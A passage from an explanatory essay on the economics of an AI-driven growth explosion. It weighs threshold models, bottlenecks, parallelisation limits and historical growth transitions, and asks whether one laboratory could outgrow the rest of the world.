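As AI takes over more tasks, growth rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks everywhere doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive. As with Engelbart's tools, the total gain over all rounds climbs sharply as k approaches 1. At 8% automation, k is about 0.6 and the total gain is 2.5 times the first gain. At 12%, the total is about ten times the first gain. An economy could therefore be close to the threshold for explosive growth while its growth still looked fairly normal. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view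 that output might provide little warning.

The low threshold depends heavily on the hardware estimate. If βH were 1, as it is for software, AI would have to perform 28% of tasks everywhere. If AI could not help with hardware research at all, the figure would be 39%. The estimate of 0.2 comes from decades in which engineers could keep shrinking transistors, and returns will be lower if physical limits leave less room for improvement. Even 39% is far from full automation, though these shares exclude tasks that machines already do.

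### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks in the other sectors. Within six years, output becomes infinite, which they call a singularity.

Full automation of software research contributes 1 to the sum, which puts the economy right at the threshold. The other sectors, at 5%, add 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.54), or about 0.33, and about three quarters of that again comes from hardware research. The total of 1.33 is clearly above the threshold, so in this simulation a small contribution from other sectors turns an uncertain explosion into a definite one.

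How soon growth reaches infinity depends on how fast AI is already improving as well as on the strength of the loop. In the one-sector feedback equation with a negative β, growth that starts at a continuous rate of g a year reaches infinity after 1 ÷ (g × |β|) years. In a weak explosion, with β at −0.1, an economy that starts growing at 3% a year would need more than 300 years. AI is improving much faster than that. The stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds a year, so the combination of chips and software improves almost tenfold a year. A loop of the same strength that started at that pace would reach infinity in a little over four years.

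This arithmetic only roughly approximates the full model, but it suggests why a date can be so close when the sum is not far above 1. It also shows how easily the date could move. Much of the recent growth in chips came from investors raising their spending very quickly, and they can't keep multiplying it at that rate unless income rises as quickly. Davidson and colleagues warn that output may take many decades to diverge if the loop is only just strong enough, and they describe the six-year result as a back-of-the-envelope illustration. The simulation also leaves out the years it can take to build chip factories and power stations.

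The result applies only once AI can do all software research, and it includes no estimate of when that might happen.

### Bottlenecks against automation

The condition assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is exactly 1. This convenient assumption removes the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti consider most important. If AI performs 13% of tasks and the number of AI workers rises a millionfold, output rises about sixfold with σ at 1. With σ at 0.5, output cannot rise by more than 32%, even if all the workers AI displaces move to the remaining tasks.

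Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter. They use the term "endogenous dampening" for AI workers becoming so plentiful that adding more has little effect. In the report's first example of two complements, with σ at 0.5, a 1% increase in AI labour initially raises output by 0.5%. Once AI labour has grown a hundredfold, another 1% raises output by only about 0.01%. The shares in the condition would shrink similarly, so their sum could start above 1 and soon fall below it.

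Automating more tasks has the opposite effect, because it raises the ceiling on output. Davidson and colleagues add bottlenecks to their model and find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. So in an economy with bottlenecks, AI would have to keep taking over new tasks after the 13% threshold is reached.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the same race within AI research. It separates progress in capability, which lets AI do tasks that only people could do before, from progress in efficiency, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers. An intelligence explosion with bottlenecks needs both. Greater capability raises the ceiling on research without adding researchers. Greater efficiency brings research closer to that ceiling by increasing the number of AI researchers, much as population growth increases the number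 of human ones.

Suppose the share of research tasks that only people can do falls by μ% (mu) whenever the technology improves by 1%. Research then keeps accelerating only if

λμ ÷ (1 − σ) > β,

where λ is the penalty for duplicated work in Jones's model. If the two sides are equal, human researchers set a limit on the growth rate. If the left side is smaller, growth eventually falls to zero, because the remaining human tasks take up more and more of the cost of research.

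If λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.5, μ must be above 0.5, which means each doubling of the technology must remove at least 29% of the tasks that still need people. If σ is 0.3, each doubling must remove 38%. AI software has recently tripled in efficiency each year. To sustain that pace with σ at 0.5, laboratories would have to automate about 42% of their remaining human research tasks every year, compared with a historical average of 1.7% in American private business.

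A laboratory can probably automate its own programming and experiments much faster than the whole economy has automated farming, factories and offices. It controls the work, the tasks are mostly digital, and it doesn't have to wait for millions of employers to act. But 42% would be hard to reach, and the last tasks may be harder to automate than the earlier ones. The figure also applies only to research. If customers in other industries adopt AI slowly, the economic feedback loop stays weak even while research accelerates.

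Jones and Tonetti therefore disagree with Davidson and colleagues less than the headline results suggest. In both analyses, bottlenecks can hold growth back and rapid automation can overcome them. Jones and Tonetti fit the pace of automation to the past and get decades of slow growth in their first simulation. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI takes over a given set of tasks, including all software research, and get explosive growth. Neither group explains how fast firms would automate tasks once doing so became far more profitable than it has ever been.

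### When researchers duplicate one another

A feedback loop driven by a growing population of AI researchers also depends on those researchers doing different things. The λ in Jones's model partly accounts for this. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only 41%. Each research term in the condition for explosive growth has to be multiplied by λ, which would raise the threshold from 13% to 23% when all sectors are automated equally, if nothing else changed.

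Economists infer diminishing returns from past growth in research effort and past progress, which let them estimate only the ratio of β to λ. If researchers duplicated more work than economists assumed, λ is lower, but new ideas were also easier to find than economists assumed, so β must be lower too. The two corrections cancel, and the threshold stays at 13%. However, the explosion takes longer. In the one-sector equation, halving both λ and β doubles the time to reach infinity from the same initial growth rate.

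*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) raises a harder problem, which is that only so many researchers can do useful work in parallel at any time. In standard growth models, including those with a λ below 1, progress can be arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. Trammell finds this implausible. A robot factory could hire every engineer alive and still not double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before the next round can start.

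Better tools can raise the limit. Trammell's examples include an accurate simulator of a production line, which lets engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. He distinguishes three possibilities:

- If such tools improve at least as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, the usual results hold.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes but takes longer.
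- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI research has delays of both kinds that Trammell describes. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish, so more chips allow more runs but don't shorten each run. Cognitive work also needs coordination, since a million AI researchers are of little use if they all have the same idea. Copies of one model are easy to brief and can share code and results instantly, which could bring a large one-time gain. But they also make similar mistakes and have similar preferences. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

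He still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, partly because individual AI researchers can also get smarter. His criticism applies most directly to forecasts of the date. Past data can show whether more research effort was worth having, but no human workforce has grown fast enough to test the limit. He proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Until someone does this, the six-year date has less support than the condition for an explosion.

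### One economy or many projects

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models the economy as a single unit, with one level of software, one level of hardware and one pool of output to reinvest. It has no separate firms that could keep discoveries from each other or fall behind. Its six-year path would be the same whether one company owned everything or a thousand shared the gains, so the model can't show whether a takeoff would be local or distributed.

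It does show what a project would have to control, or buy, to grow as fast as the whole economy. A laboratory that automated 90% of software research and had no other source of growth would have a sum of 0.9, and its progress would fade. Adding 5% automation in the other sectors would raise the sum to about 1.23. The laboratory can benefit from that automation without owning a chip company, by selling its AI to chip designers, using the revenue to buy the chips they design, and training better AI on them.

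A project that buys from other firms usually shares the gains with them. The chip designer also sells to rival laboratories, and customers in other industries can buy AI from those laboratories too. The more an explosion relies on hardware and ordinary production, the more of the feedback passes through firms that also deal with rivals. This fits Davidson's earlier paper with Hadshar and MacAskill, in which takeoffs that need more of the supply chain are slower and spread power more widely. Interdependence can make the world economy grow faster while making it harder for one project to outgrow the rest.

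Exclusive contracts would weaken this effect. A laboratory that secured most of the output of the best chip factories could keep much of the feedback to itself, as could a country with laboratories, chip firms and heavy industry within its borders. Using AI models as researchers could also make secrets easier to keep. Trammell points out that AI models, unlike human researchers, presumably won't leave a leading laboratory to found a competitor, and departing staff have been one of the main ways ideas spread.

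According to Cunningham and colleagues, a single laboratory's progress accelerates by itself, producing a local explosion, if the product of three quantities is above 1. These are the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms. One low value can keep the product below 1. With values of 1.5, 0.5 and 1, the product is 0.75, and the laboratory's progress would slow even though its return to research is high. In the network model, separate feedback loops add together, so an economy can pass the threshold when no laboratory inside it could do so alone. If laboratories can pass it alone, the network still speeds them up, but it protects the rest of the world much less.

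Hanson and Yudkowsky both think growth could become very fast, but they disagree about whether the most important feedback can happen within one project. Jones and Tonetti disagree with Davidson and colleagues mainly about how quickly machines will take over the tasks that still need people, and their models don't specify who will own the machines. Because these questions are separate, one could consistently expect explosive growth that nobody monopolises, or agree with Yudkowsky that a laboratory could outgrow the world while scarce inputs kept output figures looking ordinary. Christiano's prediction could come true in the first case but fails in the second.

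## What past growth transitions show

World economic growth has sped up sharply at least twice, first with farming and then with industry. Hanson bases much of his case for a distributed takeoff on these two transitions, which show who gained when growth sped up.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides history into long periods, called growth modes, during which world output doubled at a roughly constant pace. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. Most activities that grow faster than the economy slow down once they run into its limits. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so much that overall growth speeds up to match it.

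Most of his figures come from the economist De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, who multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. For the years before 1820, De Long inferred income from population growth, because the two had risen together between 1820 and the Second World War. He also added a fourfold increase in income since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods. Hanson replaced the earliest population figures with newer ones, partly based on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years. His preferred model fits three modes to them:

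| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The surprisingly late date for industry reflects how Hanson models transitions. He combines the output of the old mode, x, and the new mode, y, with a version of the CES formula:

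output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The larger a is, the more abrupt the transition. Hanson estimates that a was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. When farming was a tenth the size of hunting, its weight in the overall growth rate was only 0.4%. When industry was a tenth the size of the older economy, its weight was already 45%. Farming's weight rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is fewer than three of its own doublings. For industry, the same change takes about 430 years, or 67 doublings. The industrial transition is therefore quicker in years but much more gradual relative to how fast the new mode grows.

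Hanson concludes that farming substituted for hunting, since both needed the same land and workers, while industry complemented farming. Better farming freed people to work in factories, and factories supplied technology to farms. But an a of 0.094 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 1.1. The older economy would have put a ceiling on the industrial transition if σ had been below 1, but at this value it only made the transition smoother.

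The model has a mixed record on data it wasn't fitted to. When Hanson fitted it only to figures up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, well below the 37-fold growth in De Long's series. For 2000 to 2019, the full model implies a doubling time of about 13 years, but world output took 19 years to double (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). De Long's allowance for new goods may explain part of that gap.

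### The next mode

Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. If the next mode brings a similar jump, the economy's doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. But Hanson's simpler model, which adds four exponential curves together, gives estimates from about 18 days to four years. The next transition should already have happened, in 1976 or 1996, or will come between 2067 and 2120, depending on which features of past modes he expects to repeat. In the abstract of what appears to be a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within a century.

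In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that after the next growth transition, the economy would double in a week to a month. He bases this on a current doubling time of fifteen years and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, but those figures give about three weeks to three months. If the transition were as gradual as the industrial one, he expects output to be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and to grow perhaps a million-fold in the two years after that.

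He argues that no improvement confined to one small sector could cause such a jump. Farming, mining, energy and transport each account for only a small part of a rich economy, while wages make up about two thirds of income. The most plausible cause is therefore a machine that can replace people in most kinds of work. This would make the next transition very broad, but either a few companies or many could own the machines.

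### How farming spread

People in the Middle East began farming roughly 11,000 years ago. Others started independently in China, Mexico, the Andes and several other places. The archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza used the ages of early farming sites to estimate that farming crossed Europe at about one kilometre a year. It reached Greece by about 6500 BC and Britain around 4000 BC.

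Ancient DNA shows that farming spread in large part because farmers themselves moved. Britain's first farmers descended mostly from people who had lived in what is now Turkey, and the hunters already in Britain contributed little ancestry to later generations. Farming fed many more people on the same land, so farming villages kept growing and sending out settlers. Hunters could have taken up farming too, but they would have had to give up most of their way of life.

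Britain's lag of about 5,000 years was long even by the standards of the time. At Hanson's farming rate, output doubles five and a half times in 5,000 years, growing about 45-fold. Farming was distributed in the sense that thousands of villages took part and none came to control the rest. But hunters who met farmers often lost their land, so a distributed transition can still be disastrous for people outside it.

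### How industry spread

Britain industrialised first, but its economy never grew very fast. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that British output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.4% from 1780 to 1801 and 1.9% from 1801 to 1831. Even at 1.9% a year, output takes 37 years to double, so other countries had time to notice what was happening and copy it.

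Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Neither measure worked well. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, memorized the design of its spinning machines, sailed to the United States in 1789, and had a mill running in Rhode Island the following year. By 1799 the Lancashire mechanic William Cockerill was building textile machines in what is now Belgium.

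Manufacturers who had the designs for a machine didn't always profit from using it. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British inventions typically saved labour and burned coal, which paid off in Britain because wages were high and coal was cheap. Manufacturers elsewhere often did better to keep their old methods. Engineers later made the machines efficient enough to be profitable abroad, so British improvements eventually helped Britain's competitors. Germany and the United States were industrialising on a large scale by the mid-19th century, and Japan began after 1868. China and India did not grow rapidly until the late 20th century.

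The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing output:

| | 1750 | 1880 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9% | 22.9% | 13.6% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| United States | 0.1% | 14.7% | 32.0% |
| China | 32.8% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| India | 24.5% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

Britain's share of world manufacturing grew twelvefold in 130 years but never came near half, and by 1913 Germany and the United States had both overtaken it. The combined share of China and India fell from more than half to 5%, partly because other countries grew and partly because cheap factory cloth ruined many Chinese and Indian spinners and weavers. Britain's steam-powered gunboats also helped it defeat China in the war of 1839–42 and impose new terms of trade.

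Hanson argues in his June 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity* that early adopters have gained a smaller advantage with each transition. He says Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more on outsiders. Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person fit this fairly well. British income was about 40% above the Western European average in 1820, 60% above in 1870 and 40% above again in 1913. Over the same period, the Western European average rose from twice China's to about six times. Bairoch's manufacturing figures fit less well, because Britain's share of European manufacturing rose from about a twelfth to more than a third before falling back.

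### Coal, steam, iron and rail

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, first used in 1712, pumped water out of coal mines. It burned so much fuel that few people wanted one far from a mine. James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769, but he couldn't get a cylinder accurate enough to hold the steam. The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved this problem in the mid-1770s with a machine for boring cannon. In 1776, one of Watt's first commercial engines was put to work blowing air into Wilkinson's own furnace.

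Iron production also faced long delays. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, in 1709, but most ironmasters kept using charcoal for at least another forty years. Henry Cort found a good way to turn coke-smelted iron into tough wrought iron only in the 1780s. When Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on a Welsh tramway in 1804, it was too heavy for the brittle cast-iron rails. Stronger wrought-iron rails came into use around 1820, and the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. Railways then made coal cheaper to deliver and greatly increased demand for iron.

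Getting from Newcomen's engine to that railway took 118 years, largely because an advance in one industry was often of little use until another caught up. Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830 and contributed most between 1850 and 1870. The same links between industries that delayed each invention later made the whole group grow faster, so interdependence can create bottlenecks at one stage of development and feedback loops at another.

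No company controlled the whole chain. The closest to a leading project was James Watt's partnership with the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, which held the patent on the best steam engine until 1800. The partners became rich, often by charging customers a third of what they saved on fuel, but customers kept most of the savings. The partners also relied on other firms for coal, iron and many of their cylinders. Their business did not outgrow even the British economy, despite thirty years of legal protection for a crucial invention.

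### Electricity in factories

Thomas Edison's company opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share passed 50% around 1920, and productivity growth in American manufacturing surged during the following decade. Electric power already worked in 1882, but it took about forty years to have a large effect on factory output.

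The delay came mostly from the way factories were built. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove the machines through long shafts near the ceiling and leather belts. Owners built multi-storey factories to keep the machines close to the engine. At first, many simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts in place, which saved some fuel but little else. The greater gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new buildings, new machinery and engineers who knew how to plan them. Replacing a steam factory that still worked was often a waste of money, so owners waited for it to wear out.

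This delay limited electricity's effect on output. Engineers kept improving generators and motors, although slow sales probably gave them less money to do it with. The delay also didn't help any single company get far ahead, because several large American and German manufacturers sold similar equipment. If AI spreads in the same way, its effect on output could lag decades behind its abilities, even if those abilities improve very quickly. Companies can install AI software faster than they can put up a new building, but they may still have to reorganise their work before they gain much from it.

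### Testing Christiano's criterion

AI Impacts used past growth to test a general version of Christiano's prediction that a four-year doubling of world output will come before a one-year doubling. For each doubling of world output, the researchers checked whether an earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long. Their figures came from Wikipedia, which had taken most of them from De Long.

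Two periods appear to be exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without having doubled within any earlier 24,000-year period, though records from that time are sparse. The doubling in the three centuries after 1300 was nearly a third exception, but output had fallen during the previous two centuries, so part of this growth was a recovery.

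The Industrial Revolution fits Christiano's pattern. In De Long's preferred series, world output more than doubled between 1600 and 1800, then doubled again by 1850. The most recent transition, which also has the best data, therefore came with plenty of warning by this test.

The exceptions are much weaker evidence. De Long puts world output at 0.43 billion dollars in 8000 BC, 0.77 billion in 4000 BC and 1.59 billion in 3000 BC. If the figure for 4000 BC were 12% too low, output would have doubled in the 4,000 years before that date, and the first exception would disappear. An error of that size would not be surprising, since De Long reports that one estimate of world population around 5000 BC is about eight times as high as the others.

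### How much of the data is guesswork

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to find out where such figures come from. De Long used a population series compiled by the economist Michael Kremer, and as far as Garfinkel could tell, its estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Both of AI Impacts' exceptions fall within that period. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six population datasets and calls the approach behind all of them "educated guess-work". The datasets mostly agree, but De Long warns that agreement doesn't make them correct.

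Garfinkel mainly tested a different account of history, in which the growth rate has risen steadily with the size of the economy since farming began. On this account, farming and industry are parts of a single accelerating curve, driven by a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, which let the world support more people. He found very little evidence for the curve before modern times. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but this could have been a one-off change.

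The earlier trend in Kremer's data is sensitive to his estimate of the population in AD 1. By his figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and about every 1,130 years from AD 1 to 1500, so growth accelerated. If the population in AD 1 was instead one and a half times his estimate, the doubling time was about 1,670 years before that date and 2,030 years after it, so growth slowed.

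Christiano agreed that these figures are too noisy to use, but said that removing them barely changes his view, because growth after 1500 clearly accelerated and the data for that period are better. He also thinks a model with three separate modes has an unfair advantage, because its many adjustable numbers would help it fit almost any history. He suggests that people take it seriously mostly because they already think of farming and industry as distinct revolutions.

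### One curve or several jumps

Roodman's paper gives the most careful version of the single curve. He estimates that each time world output doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long. His model also allows for random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention. When he fits it to output since 10,000 BC, most of the historical figures fall close to the middle of the range it predicts. Projecting the model forward leads to infinite output, with a median date of 2047.

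Curves like this have mispredicted growth before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. Roodman finds that his model gives a low probability to both the surge in growth during the 19th century and the steadiness of growth in recent decades. He thinks the projection suggests that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth make it look, and that output might greatly increase or collapse, though he doesn't expect it to become infinite.

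AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth fell well behind the long-run trend during the 20th century. One likely reason is that people in rich countries have fewer children, so higher output no longer leads to many more people who can come up with ideas. AI that does research could restore the link between output and new ideas. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though the current one may be different.

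Hanson's modes fit the data more closely than a simple accelerating curve, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%. But that curve allowed for no random shocks, so the comparison is a poor test against Roodman's model. Hanson's finding that farming took over sharply is also uncertain. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he says that data on early farming are pretty poor, and that his theory implies a transition about as smooth as the industrial one, with growth speeding up gradually between 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. That implication is hard to reconcile with the values of 2.4 and 0.094 in his paper.

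A more basic objection is that two transitions, or three counting the arrival of humans, are too few to establish a pattern. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz asks why anyone should expect another transition, or expect it to follow a simple formula. Ege Erdil replies that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast needs some model of how often such changes happen. This is a fair defence of using history to set rough odds, but it does little to support an estimate as precise as 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

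In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argues that another large acceleration is plausible this century whether past growth followed one curve or jumped between separate modes, though he finds the case somewhat weaker if it jumped. Neither reading helps determine whether the acceleration would be local, because both use world totals.

### From farms and factories to AI

The evidence about who gained is better than the evidence about growth rates, at least for industry. It favours Hanson, because the regions that gained had many competing firms. But it covers only technologies that people invented and improved while their brains stayed much the same, so it can't refute Yudkowsky's claim that an AI able to improve itself would break the pattern.

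Hanson gives three reasons why early adopters have gained less each time, but not all of them apply to AI. The first is that fewer generations now pass during each doubling of the economy. If a generation lasts 25 years, about 9,000 passed during each doubling in the hunting era and 36 in the farming era, but less than one passes during a fifteen-year doubling today. A lineage with an advantage therefore has fewer generations to outbreed the others before output doubles. Hanson concedes that this reason depends on generation times, and a computer can copy an AI in minutes.

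His second reason is that people have become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread without its discoverers displacing everyone else. One reader objected that a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers, whereas farms and factories are hard to hide. The third reason is interdependence. Firms and regions find it harder to displace others they rely on, and trade now links most of the world. This is probably the strongest of the three reasons for AI, but it protects only those whose products or services the leader still needs.

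A follower's disadvantage depends on how much the leader grows during the lag, so the lengths of past lags are not much comfort by themselves. A country fifty years behind industrial Britain was about 1.4 British doublings behind, so Britain had grown to roughly two and a half times its earlier size by the time the follower reached the same stage. If output doubled every two weeks, a project six months behind would be 13 doublings behind, and the leader would have grown about 8,000-fold. The project would have to be less than three weeks behind to do as well as Britain's early followers.

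## Can AI research accelerate on a fixed stock of chips and people?

A laboratory could outgrow the world most easily if it could keep speeding up its AI research with only the chips and staff it already had. It wouldn't have to rely on suppliers who might refuse to sell, or who also sold to its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs. If better software alone drives the acceleration, on a fixed stock of chips, it is a software intelligence explosion.

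Laboratories use computing capacity, or compute, in three main ways. They use training compute to build models, experimental compute to test ideas for better models, and inference compute to run finished models, including any that do research. A shortage of any of the three could slow research.

Inference compute looks the most plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work on a research task. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, assuming expert-level AI needs no more compute than today's models. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but leading companies now employ only thousands of human researchers.

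If AI did all the research, progress would speed up as long as the return to research, r, was above 1. In Jones's model, r equals λ ÷ β and is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r for three branches of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the averages from that work and assume that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, as it has recently. Each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, so after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

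This forecast is sensitive to uncertain estimates and assumptions. In two of the three branches, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1. The averages also imply a λ of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times as fast, but Jones's model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. Past estimates of r may also be too high, because laboratories were buying many more chips in the same years, and some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on them. The forecast also assumes that neither data nor experimental compute runs short.

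### When experiments run short

AI researchers can use less compute by designing and choosing experiments more carefully, but they still have to test some ideas on real chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and experimental compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

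The method relies on prices. When chips become cheaper relative to wages, a company minimizing its costs will use more compute per employee, and σ describes how much more. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2.58 uses six times as much compute per employee, while one with a σ of zero doesn't change the ratio.

In their baseline version, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, so researchers and compute are strong substitutes. They then try a version that counts experiments instead of chips. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier model to be informative, the same research compute allows fewer experiments as frontier models grow. In this version, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are perfect complements,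 so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, so they appear to have substituted compute for labor. But frontier models grew so fast that the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without experiments.

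The two results lead to very different conditions for a software intelligence explosion after AI becomes able to replace human researchers:

| σ between researchers and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ times the weight of labour in research is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible because, if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without help from AI.

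More efficient software doesn't remove a shortage of frontier-sized experiments, because it reduces the compute needed to train the experimental models and the frontier models by the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments could help. If researchers can predict how an idea will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed factor of a thousand only postpones the bottleneck. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to prevent the bottleneck from returning.

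The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But Epoch AI has estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The assumption also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data, although the −0.10 estimate is meant to measure how much that number matters. The baseline result isn't secure either, because it falls to 0.89, just below 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently.

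### Algorithms that need larger models

Training compute could run short too, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, projected the results to frontier size, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale, such as the transformer, contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the rest contributed about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year. If that 9% is a good guide to progress on fixed training compute, software has improved far more slowly than the usual estimate of a tripling each year.

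Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

They also suggest that history might be misleading because laboratories expected their training runs to keep growing, which gave them good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that made better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but past data can't confirm it because leading laboratories kept adding chips throughout the period.

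### What one more point of capability has to bring

Cunningham and colleagues look for a condition that doesn't require an exact value of σ. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. The strength of the feedback loop is the product of three quantities:

1. The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so they set this at 1.
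2. The response of capability to efficiency. Doubling the compute used to train a model raises its score by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same, so one more point takes about 15% more efficiency.
3. The response of research effort to capability, for which they have almost no data.

The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15%, because that extra effort eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient, which is enough to gain another point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

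They then estimate the actual response. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI may not have been speeding up engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To meet the 15% condition, AI would have had to multiply research effort more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

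By this estimate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. But several of the inputs are guesses. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of engineers employed by the company that makes the AI, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes engineering tasks, which are only part of research. The return to research could easily be wrong as well, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the verdict:

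| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| AI makes researchers twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

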